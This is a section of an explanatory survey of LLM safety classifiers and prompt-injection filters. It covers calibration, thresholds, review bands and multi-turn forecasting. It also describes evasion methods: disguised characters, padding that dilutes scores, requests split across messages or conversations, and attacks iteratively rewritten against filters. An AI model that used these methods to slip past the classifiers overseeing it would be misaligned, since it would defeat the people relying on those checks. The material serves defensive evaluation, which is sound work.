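Newer models have similar problems. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.8% for their own LLaDA-Guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two types of guard model that can process both images and text. The type that returns only a label had an ECE of 4.3%. In the type that writes out its reasoning first, 99.8% of the scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, which leaves the operator almost no intermediate thresholds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the reasoning model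 kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to improve calibration after training. It divides the classifier's total z by a constant T before converting it to a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z/T))

If T is greater than 1, every score moves towards 0.5. Engineers choose the T that best fits the probabilities to the labels in a validation set. For DeBERTa, Shire and Kim found an average T of 2.02, which would change a score of 0.98 to 0.87. Temperature scaling reduced DeBERTa's ECE from 1.14% to 0.52%. In the comparison of image-and-text models, it reduced the label-only model's ECE to 1.5%.

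When there is no validation set, Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration, which estimates how strongly a model favours one label on an input with no real content and corrects for that bias. They found it particularly effective for classifying prompts, while temperature scaling worked better for replies.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores. An operator who sets the threshold from a false-positive budget will therefore flag the same prompts before and after scaling, as long as they reset the threshold on the new scores. Scaling matters when the operator uses the cost formula, or when another program uses the score as a probability.

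A low ECE on familiar prompts also doesn't guarantee a low ECE on new ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that calibration gets worse faster than accuracy when the data changes, although it bases this on a worked example, not a broad experiment. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa is a clearer example, because its ECE was just over 1% in the ordinary test, but its confidence was often close to 100% when it wrongly flagged hard-benign prompts.

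### Why tuning the threshold didn't stop over-blocking

Shire and Kim tested whether a better threshold could fix this problem. In DeBERTa's five training runs, which differed only in their random starting point, the thresholds with the highest validation F1 were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904.

Despite this instability, the five versions had nearly the same F1 on the ordinary test, because most scores were so close to 0 or 1 that moving the threshold changed few decisions. But the instability also means the data gave little guidance about where to set the threshold, so an operator shouldn't treat the chosen number as precise or assume it will still be the best one after retraining.

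Shire and Kim then tried every threshold for each detector, looking for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the hard-benign prompts from public collections. No detector had such a threshold in any training run.

| Detector | Thresholds with the highest F1 | Public hard-benign prompts flagged at those thresholds | Lowest share flagged with F1 of at least 0.95 | Lowest share in any one run |
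|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.518 | 45.1% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.112 to 0.664 | 47.1% | 27.7% | 12.3% |
| DeBERTa | 0.010 to 0.904 | 32.8% | 22.6% | 15.0% |

*The third and fourth columns are averages over five training runs. TF-IDF gives the same result every time.*

Meeting the F1 requirement of 0.95 requires high recall, since even a detector with no false alarms would need to catch 90.5% of attacks. When Shire and Kim dropped the requirement and used the hard-benign labels themselves to choose the threshold, DistilBERT could reach a false-positive rate of 5% on the full hard-benign set, but its recall fell to 79%. An operator in a security company might accept that tradeoff, but would probably get slightly worse results in practice because the operator wouldn't have those labels when choosing the threshold.

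Tuning the threshold helped so little because most scores were close to 0 or 1. In the training run where DeBERTa gave 32% of the hard-benign prompts a score of at least 0.9, another 63% scored 0.1 or less. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would have kept only about one in twenty of these prompts from being flagged. Temperature scaling did not help either. At a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa flagged 38.25% of the full hard-benign set both before and after scaling.

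A threshold divides a ranked list of prompts in two. If a harmless prompt scores 0.95, any threshold that lets it through also lets through every attack that scores less than 0.95. Changing the threshold can't improve the ranking. That takes different training data, a different model or more information about the request.

DeBERTa ranks attacks above harmless prompts almost perfectly in the ordinary test, but it ranks many of the hard-benign prompts above some of the attacks. Shire and Kim conclude from the first result that over-blocking is "not a ranking failure". For an operator whose users send prompts like the hard-benign ones, it is a ranking failure that the ordinary test does not reveal.

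The ready-made detectors had the same difficulty. Shire and Kim searched for the threshold that gave the best F1 score for ProtectAI's model and got 0.002, compared with the default of 0.5. The lower threshold raised recall in the ordinary test from 86% to 91%, but also raised the share of hard-benign prompts flagged from 22% to 32%. For DeBERTa-PI, the search gave a threshold of 0.986, and the detector still flagged 69% of the hard-benign prompts.

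### Sending uncertain prompts for a second look

An operator can use two thresholds instead of one. The classifier passes prompts below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person or a stronger model.

Suppose a review costs $0.50 and always gives the right answer, and the other costs are still $2 and $98. Reviewing a prompt is cheaper than passing it when 98p is more than 0.50, which means p is above about 0.5%. Reviewing is cheaper than blocking when 2 × (1 − p) is more than 0.50, which means p is below 75%. The operator should review prompts between these two thresholds. If a review cost more than $1.96, it would never be worth it, and the single threshold of 2% would be best.

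These percentages are corrected probabilities. If a classifier was trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, and one prompt in 1,000 in its traffic is an attack, the review band would run from a raw score of about 0.84 to 0.9997. A band in the middle of the raw scale would miss the most important cases. If DeBERTa sent only scores between 0.1 and 0.9 for review, reviewers would see about 5% of the hard-benign prompts, and the classifier would block another 32% without review.

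A second model can remove many false alarms. In the opening example with a 1% false-positive rate, suppose the operator sends all 10,890 flagged prompts to a stronger model that flags 95% of the attacks among them and 5% of the harmless prompts. It would block 855 attacks and about 500 harmless prompts, so 63% of blocks would be correct instead of 8%. This slower model would process only about 1% of the traffic. However, the prompts that the first model misclassifies are harder than average, and a second model with similar training may make the same mistakes.

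Akinrele and Gowda tested a similar design, in which their embedding-based detector passed its uncertain prompts to another detector or to a small model that combined several scores. On the broad test of harmful requests, three versions of this design had a macro-F1 within about 0.02 of the original detector's. But their recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 7.6%, 2.2% and zero, compared with 18.7% for the original.

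The likely cause is that the versions mixed scores from different models in one ranking. If the second model tends to give higher scores, a harmless prompt that it scores can rank above an attack that the first model detected with high confidence. An operator can avoid this by giving each model its own threshold and combining the decisions instead of the scores.

Review bands need a reliable measure of uncertainty. In *UniGuard* (2026), a guardrail decides a case only when its confidence is above a chosen threshold, and defers other cases to a person or a stronger model. The paper recommends checking coverage, the share of cases the guardrail decides itself, as well as F1 on those cases, because a badly calibrated guardrail can get a high F1 by deciding just a few easy ones. Coverage on unfamiliar types of input was substantially higher when the researchers added a term to the training to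 improve calibration.

A separate model can also estimate how likely the classifier's verdict is to be right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such models on unfamiliar datasets and found that even the best pairing of model and guardrail had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20.6%. But the estimates were good at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones. An operator could therefore send the 1% of verdicts with the lowest estimates to its reviewers, but it shouldn't assume that a verdict with a 90% estimate has a 90% chance of being right.

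### Adjusting the threshold to a stricter or looser policy

Operators can also disagree about what counts as harmful. A children's education service might block any sexual content, while a service for adults might block only the most serious cases. A classifier trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels estimates how likely a prompt is to break the policy used to assign those labels. Lowering its threshold blocks more prompts that are doubtful under that policy, but these aren't necessarily the additional prompts a stricter policy would block.

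In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to return a severity score from 0 to 100, so that each operator can choose its own cut-off. They divide the scale into five equal tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. A strict policy allows only benign prompts (a threshold of 20), a moderate one also allows low severity (40), and a loose one allows everything up to moderate severity (60).

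Ding and colleagues created training data by having a large language model score prompts using written criteria for each tier. These scores sometimes contradicted the prompts' original labels, so they rescaled the scores to 0–40 for prompts labeled "safe" and 40–100 for those labeled "unsafe". For example, a raw score of 70 becomes 28 for a "safe" prompt and 82 for an "unsafe" one. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on this data, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for naming the right category and getting close to the target score.

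This rescaling weakens the link between the scores and the tiers. An "unsafe" prompt with a raw score of 50 is in the middle of the moderate tier, which a loose policy should allow, but its new score is 70, above the loose threshold of 60. Ding and colleagues also offer the option of choosing the threshold by trying every value on a small validation set labelled under the operator's own policy. That seems safer than relying on the preset numbers.

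They tested FlexGuard on 2,000 prompts with human-checked severity labels. The table gives F1 under each policy.

| Classifier | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, preset thresholds | 80.6% | 83.6% | 76.6% |
| FlexGuard, thresholds from validation data | 84.0% | 83.1% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, thresholds from validation data | 83.0% | 75.2% | 67.1% |
| WildGuard 7B, thresholds from validation data | 78.8% | 74.4% | 59.2% |
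| GPT-5, given a description of each policy | 71.0% | 77.6% | 71.3% |

Qwen3Guard is almost as good as FlexGuard under the strict policy but much worse under the loose one. Part of its decline occurs because F1 tends to fall as harmful prompts become rarer, and only a quarter of the prompts count as harmful under the loose policy, compared with half under the strict one. A classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67% under the strict policy and 40% under the loose one. The rarity of harmful prompts doesn't explain FlexGuard's lead, since every classifier was tested on the same prompts.

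FlexGuard had an advantage because its training scores came from the same severity tiers that defined the correct answers. On five public benchmarks with ordinary safe and unsafe labels, its average F1 was 84.0%, the same as Qwen3Guard's in its looser setting and slightly below the best competitor's 84.4%. FlexGuard's main benefit is therefore that it adapts to different policies.

Ding and colleagues call the score "calibrated", by which they mean that it tracks severity. This makes it closer to an estimate of C_fn, the damage a miss would do. A score of 60 doesn't mean that a prompt has a 60% chance of being harmful, so an operator can't use the score as p in the cost formula.

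### Cloudflare's score

Cloudflare lets customers set the threshold for prompt injection. According to Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection*, its security product gives each prompt a score from 1 to 99. Scores from 1 to 19 indicate a high likelihood of injection, 20 to 49 a moderate likelihood, and 50 to 99 a low one. The customer writes a rule that acts on any prompt scoring below a chosen number, so raising the number blocks more prompts. With most of the other classifiers described here, raising the threshold blocks fewer.

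Cloudflare suggests blocking prompts that score below 50 for strict protection, below 30 for most applications, and below 20 to stop only the clearest cases. A customer can also combine responses, for instance by blocking prompts that score below 20 and giving a challenge to users whose prompts score between 20 and 40. This slows down automated attacks without shutting out real people. The challenge is a simple second check, but it tests whether the sender is a bot, not whether the prompt is harmful.

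A rule can combine the score with other evidence. One of Cloudflare's examples blocks prompts that score below 30 if the sender also looks like a bot. This works like an interaction term, because the rule blocks a moderately suspicious prompt only when the second cue is present.

Cloudflare advises customers to start by logging, but not blocking, prompts that score below about 40. They should then read the logged prompts, lower the cut-off if many are legitimate, raise it if attacks are getting through, and switch to blocking once they are confident.

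Reviewers can find false alarms by reading the log, but not attacks that scored above the cut-off, because the rule doesn't log them. In the opening example with a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier misses 100 attacks among about 989,000 unflagged prompts, so a reviewer checking those prompts at random would have to read almost 10,000 on average to find one. It is more efficient to read prompts that score just above the cut-off, follow up reports of abuse, and send known attacks through the system to see how they score.

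## How do attackers disguise, split or separate the cues, and what still catches them?

A classifier can only combine the cues it finds. Most of the rules and models described so far assume that a sensitive term is spelled normally, appears near its instruction, and is in the same message as the rest of the request. An attacker can break any of these assumptions and still make the same harmful request. Some defences are easy, such as correcting the spelling before matching. It is much harder to catch a request spread over several messages, or an attacker who keeps changing the wording until something works.

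### Disguised words

The simplest disguise changes the characters of a word but leaves it readable. An attacker might replace letters with similar-looking digits or letters from another alphabet, or insert invisible characters. The altered word no longer matches a word list. A TF-IDF classifier drops it because it isn't in the vocabulary, while an encoder breaks it into unfamiliar fragments that carry less of its meaning.

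Normalisation converts the text to a standard form before the classifier scores it. No single conversion handles every disguise, and most have side effects.

| Disguise | What restores the word | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Decorative or full-width versions of letters | NFKC, the standard Unicode conversion | Changes some mathematical notation |
| Invisible characters | Deleting them | Some languages and emoji need these characters |
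| Lookalike letters from other alphabets | A table of lookalikes, such as the Unicode Consortium's | Garbles text that is really in those alphabets |
| Digits or symbols in place of letters | A table of common substitutions | Can turn product codes into words |

An operator should therefore send the original text to the chatbot and use the cleaned copy only for detection. The operator can also score both copies and keep the higher score. If each copy has a false-positive rate of 1%, the combined rate will be between 1% and 2%. If an order to ignore earlier rules appears only in the cleaned copy, somebody probably hid it. Small differences between the copies are weak evidence of hiding, because text copied from a PDF often contains joined letters that NFKC separates.

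Shire and Kim measured the effect of disguise with 405 attacks from their ordinary test set that contain altered, lookalike or invisible characters.

| Detector | All attacks in the ordinary test flagged | Disguised attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| DistilBERT | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| DeBERTa | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 90.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.9% | 32.3% |
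| Llama Guard 3 1B | 42.0% | 48.4% |

*The first three figures in the middle column are calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates.*

These disguises made little difference. Three of the four ready-made detectors caught a larger share of the disguised attacks than of attacks in general, possibly because the strange characters raised the scores or because the disguised attacks were cruder in other ways. The fourth, PromptGuard 2, caught a smaller share, but the difference was only about 18 attacks.

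Shire and Kim trained three detectors on the same kinds of disguise they were tested on, so the detectors' high scores may not carry over to new kinds. The test set also contains only attacks, so a detector could get a perfect score by flagging every prompt with odd characters. DeBERTa-PI's 97% is less impressive because it also flags 80% of the hard-benign prompts.

### What cleaning cannot restore

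Normalisation doesn't help when a prompt makes the same request in different, correctly spelled words. Such rewording is a bigger problem for word lists than disguise is. The keyword detector in *PIDS-Bench* missed about 2,000 of the 2,070 attacks in the ordinary test. Even if perfect normalisation had let it catch all 405 disguised attacks, it would still have missed nearly 1,600.

Euphemisms are even harder to detect, because the replacement is a common word with a harmless meaning. Adding it to the list of sensitive terms would block everyone who uses it normally. A classifier that processes the whole prompt can sometimes detect the intended meaning, for example when the quantities or safety precautions in a supposed recipe make no sense for food. If the prompt contains no such clue, the operator may still catch the attack by checking the model's reply.

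Training on paraphrases also helps a classifier catch reworded attacks. An engineer can have a language model rewrite known attacks in many styles, label the results as attacks and add them to the training data. The harmless prompts need rewriting too, just as the harmless prompts in HaloGuard needed translating.

### Cues that are far apart

An attacker can also leave every word intact and move the cues apart. Rules that require two cues to be close together, such as the 140-character window in the Instruction Boundary Violation Score, then no longer match. Widening the window brings back the false alarms that the narrow one was meant to prevent. Suppose two harmless words each appear at random about once every 5,000 characters in a long document. The chance that one occurs within 140 characters of a given occurrence of the other, on either side, is 5%. Within 1,000 characters, it is 33%.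 A wide window is therefore practical only for cues that harmless text rarely contains.

Encoders have a different weakness in their limited input length. If an encoder accepts 512 tokens and the operator cuts off longer prompts, the encoder never scores an attack placed after the 512th token. Training can't fix this, so the operator has to split the prompt into chunks and score every one.

The chunks should overlap, because otherwise a boundary can fall between two cues that belong together. With chunks of 512 tokens that start every 256 tokens, any two cues within 256 tokens of each other appear together in at least one chunk. A 4,000-token prompt needs 15 such chunks instead of eight without overlap, which nearly doubles the computation.

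More chunks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each chunk of a harmless prompt had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt with 15 chunks would have a 14% chance of being flagged. Real chunks overlap and share a subject, so the true figure should be lower. But an operator who wants to flag only 1% of long harmless prompts might need a false-alarm rate as low as 0.07% per chunk. The operator should choose the threshold by testing whole prompts of realistic length.

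Padding can weaken a cue even when the classifier processes all the text. Common TF-IDF software scales each prompt's values so that their squares add up to 1. If all terms have equal value, each gets 0.32 in a prompt with ten different terms and 0.03 in a prompt with 1,000. An attacker can therefore remove nine tenths of a cue's effect by adding harmless text. Encoders that average their word vectors have a similar problem. Scoring the prompt in chunks and using the highest score avoids most of this dilution.

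A length penalty needs a cap, like the small one in the Instruction Boundary Violation Score. If the penalty grew with every extra token, an attacker could lower the score as far as they wanted by adding filler.

Padding can also raise scores. *PIDS-Bench* includes padded prompts as well as the JSON and system-prompt versions described earlier. Across all three, ProtectAI's model flagged 45% of the hard-benign prompts and DeBERTa-PI flagged all of them. A detector that catches padded attacks by reacting to the padding would be useless for an application that sends it long documents.

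### Requests split over several messages

A classifier that receives one message at a time cannot combine a sensitive term in one message with a how-to request in the next, and each message may be an ordinary question on its own. *PIDS-Bench* tests only single messages, so its scores do not measure how well a classifier detects this type of attack.

One remedy is to give the classifier the whole conversation. But conversations are often longer than single prompts, so they are more likely to exceed a fixed input limit, and the oldest messages drop out first. Longer conversations can also accumulate more unrelated cues.

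Adding up the scores of successive messages makes the second problem worse. Suppose an operator keeps a running total, reducing it by a fifth before adding each new score, and blocks the conversation at 3.6. Under the Instruction Boundary Violation Score, a single override order would reach that limit, and so would a security analyst who mentions malware, worth 0.9 points, in eight messages in a row. A total can't show whether the parts fit together into something harmful, which is what matters.

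### Forecasting where a conversation is heading

*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAST, a system that tries to recognise a dangerous combination before it is complete. After each turn (one user message and the chatbot's reply), RECAST estimates whether the conversation will become unsafe within the next three turns.

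RECAST represents each turn as an embedding, then looks for relevant material in two places, the last few turns and a longer-term memory of the conversation. This gives it one list of numbers for recent evidence and another for older evidence. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and passes all three to a small network:

state = network(recent, older, recent × older)

The product is an interaction term across time, so a subject from early in the conversation can count for more when a later question uses it. RECAST also calculates how the three lists have changed since the previous turn, and another network processes the whole sequence of states and changes.

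RECAST outputs a set of probabilities. If it gave a 10% chance that the conversation would become unsafe in one turn, 20% in two turns and 30% in three, the total risk would be 60%. It issues a warning when the total passes a threshold, such as 50%.

Lin and colleagues built a collection of 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful, covering seven categories of harm. To make hard examples, they rewrote the dangerous turns of harmful conversations to ask about safety instead. In one pair, both users spend four turns on preventing vehicle theft, and RECAST rates the risk at 11% or less. On the fifth turn, one user starts compiling the information into a list of weaknesses, and the risk rating jumps to 85%, one turn before that conversation reaches a usable method of theft. The other conversation stays on prevention and keeps a low score.

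On average, RECAST predicted 88.3% of the safety failures, 2.41 turns ahead, and raised false alarms in 12.3% of cases. It predicted 79.4% of failures in conversations of up to three turns and 93.2% in those of eight or more, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 5.3% to 19.3%. The false-alarm rate also varied by subject, from 2.4% for misinformation and hate to 24.6% for privacy.

A false-alarm rate of 12.3% is far too high for automatic blocking. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than one warning in 100 would be correct. Ordinary conversations should produce fewer false alarms than these deliberately difficult ones, but probably not few enough. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced false alarms only from 18.6% to 9.8%. It would make more sense for a warning to trigger a check that uses more compute.

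The interaction term, which is the product of recent and older evidence, may be no more important than any other part. Removing it raised false alarms from 12.3% to 19.5% and lowered the share of failures predicted from 88.3% to 83.5%. But removing the recent evidence, the older evidence or the record of changes raised false alarms by almost as much, to between 18.3% and 19.4%.

Lin and colleagues also used RECAST to defend three chatbots against four published multi-turn attacks. The table shows the results for one of these attacks, ActorAttack, on Qwen2-7B.

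| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.5% |
| THRD, which uses the conversation history | 48.7% |
| RECAST | 43.4% |
| RECAST with Qwen3Guard | 38.8% |

The two methods designed to follow a conversation's history clearly did better than the two general safety classifiers. RECAST had an advantage over the others here because its training data included ActorAttack. Averaged over all attacks and chatbots, the attack success rate fell from 71.5% without a defence to 45.9% with RECAST and 45.7% with THRD, so RECAST had no overall lead over THRD.

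These results are much worse than expected from the early-warning figures. If RECAST had warned of 88% of failures and every warning had ended the conversation, attack success would have fallen from 71.5% to about 8%. Either these attacks were harder to foresee than the conversations behind the 88%, or warnings often failed to stop them. Either way, 45.9% is the better guide to how much protection an operator would get. The system adds only about 0.05 seconds per turn.

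### Checking the prompt and the reply together

An attacker can also put all the parts of a split request in one message. A long prompt might contain several harmless-looking fragments for the model to connect, so that a check of the prompt finds no complete request. Checking the reply on its own can also fail if the reply uses words whose real meaning is clear only from the prompt.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a classifier that closes this gap by judging each reply in the context of its prompt. Because it can compare the two, it doesn't have to recognise every fragment in advance. When people tried to break through the company's safeguards, this change more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks.

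Running the joint check on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic first screens all exchanges with a lightweight classifier and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger model. Anthropic also uses probes, small classifiers that work on the chatbot's activations, as Fomin's detector does. The first stage can raise many false alarms because the user doesn't notice them.

According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on the same system, the previous generation required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic, while the new one refuses 0.05%. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, so the false-positive rate should be even lower. The tests included more than 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat the system, which is stronger evidence than testing against a fixed list of old attacks.

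### Asking the model to assess the whole conversation

In Anthropic's self-assessment, Claude gives a verdict after each of its replies, taking all the earlier turns into account. It could therefore recognise that a harmless question in the second message became part of something dangerous in the tenth. The self-assessment has run since June 2026, and Business Today reports that it covers a large part of Claude's traffic worldwide.

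Reviewing a whole conversation after every turn would normally take a lot of computation, since a separate classifier has to process all of it again. Claude has already processed the conversation in order to reply. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bengali news article, reports that Claude's review takes about ten extra tokens per check and less than 2% more computation.

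Self-assessment had a recall of 78%, measured against a stronger classifier, across all kinds of harmful conversations. These include conversations where the user asks openly, so recall for split requests could be quite different. A test on unfamiliar kinds of misuse is more relevant. Prothom Alo reports that when researchers left certain examples of fraud and cyberattacks out of the training data, Claude still caught 90% of them.

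When Claude assesses its own conversation, the text that persuaded it to give a harmful answer is still in its context and may mislead it again. Anthropic acknowledges that the method can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to avoid detection. A separate classifier with different training is less likely to make the same mistake, so there is good reason to use both. Because self-assessment only marks conversations for investigation, a split request may already have succeeded by the time it is caught.

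### Requests spread over separate conversations

None of these methods helps much if the attacker starts a new conversation for each part. The operator then has to connect activity across conversations, and perhaps across accounts.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a public beta for business customers, looks for patterns of this kind. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi gives the example of an operation against roughly 50 organisations whose attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it opens a case for the customer's security team to review, listing the type of harm and the conversations involved.

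Connecting conversations requires storing them, and many companies don't want an AI provider to keep theirs. Under this arrangement, customers store the transcripts themselves, and Anthropic receives information about the cases but not the prompts or replies. This protects confidential data but leaves the judgement to the customer's staff. If a staff member is the attacker, or if the security team has no time to read the cases, a correct warning may have no effect.

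### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Most results in the earlier sections come from static tests, in which researchers collect a set of attacks and run each one once, but a real attacker who fails can try again.

In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) compared the two situations for instructions hidden in documents. In their tests, an AI agent carries out a task such as making a payment, and some of the text it retrieves contains an attacker's order. A filter tries to remove the order before the agent processes the text. This differs from a user typing a harmful request, but several of the filters are detectors that operators also use on prompts.

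For the static test, Liu and colleagues used a standard attack from the AgentDojo benchmark. For the adaptive test, a language model rewrote each hidden order over six rounds, based on whether the previous version had worked against the defence being tested. The table shows average results over AgentDojo's three groups of tasks (banking, workplace chat and travel), with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The last column shows the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

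| Defence | Static attacks that succeeded | Adapted attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 65.8% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 56.1% | 49.7% | 62.6% |
| PromptLocate | 43.8% | 21.0% | 60.5% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% | 64.2% |
| ProtectAI | 7.9% | 16.0% | 47.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
| CAD, Liu and colleagues' own filter | 0.0% | 8.0% | 57.6% |

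PIGuard stopped every static attack, so testing it only against those would have made it look safe, but more than a quarter of the adapted attacks succeeded. On the banking tasks, the adapted attacks succeeded 56.2% of the time, not far below the 67.4% they achieved without any defence. On the travel tasks, they succeeded 8.6% of the time.

The adapted attacks were sometimes weaker than the standard attack. They succeeded less often when there was no defence, and less than half as often against PromptLocate. That doesn't make PromptLocate a good defence against a determined attacker, who could use the standard attack instead. An operator should judge each defence by the attack that succeeds more often against it, which gives success rates of 43.8% for PromptLocate and 26.7% for PIGuard. Both figures are lower bounds, since six rounds of rewriting are not many.

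CAD holds up better partly because it takes account of the surrounding text and the user's request. For each sentence, it uses an embedding of the sentence itself and a second list of numbers:

embedding(request + whole document) − embedding(request + document without the sentence)

The difference represents what the sentence adds. An instruction to transfer money might fit a document about paying an invoice but not a restaurant review, even with identical wording. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with longer tasks, removing the surrounding text from this calculation cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 36.7% to 16.7%. The success rate of adapted attacks also fell, from 8.6% to 4.9%, but only because the filter deleted so much that the agent could do little.

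Liu and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which means training the filter on attacks that someone has altered to evade it. They had a language model paraphrase the malicious sentences in seven styles and gave these paraphrases a share α of the weight in training:

loss = α × error on paraphrased attacks + (1 − α) × error on original data

| Weight of paraphrases (α) | Adapted attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
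|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 57.6% |
| 0.005 | 6.6% | 57.1% |
| 0.01 | 3.8% | 50.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 41.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 24.6% |

The paraphrases came from a different language model that had no feedback from the filter, yet they prepared the filter for attacks that did use feedback. This is encouraging because simple paraphrases are easy to produce. Liu and colleagues describe the loss of performance from stopping every adapted attack on AgentDojo as modest, but at α = 0.05 the agent completes about a quarter fewer tasks than before, which many customers would not accept. The loss was small for banking and large for tasks on the software platform GitHub, where the extra training added little security, so each operator has to find its own setting.

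Operators can also slow adaptation by limiting an attacker's attempts. Suppose each rewritten version of an attack has an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier. After 20 attempts, the attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success. If the operator suspends the account at the third flag, the chance falls to 14%. An attacker with many accounts can start again, so the operator needs some way to link them.

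The same rule would work badly with a high false-positive rate. If 1% of harmless prompts are flagged, a customer who sends 500 of them has an 88% chance of collecting at least three flags. At 0.1%, the chance is about 1.4%. The operator could do better by counting only flags for similar prompts within a short period, since repeated rewording of one blocked request is more suspicious than three unrelated flags in a month.
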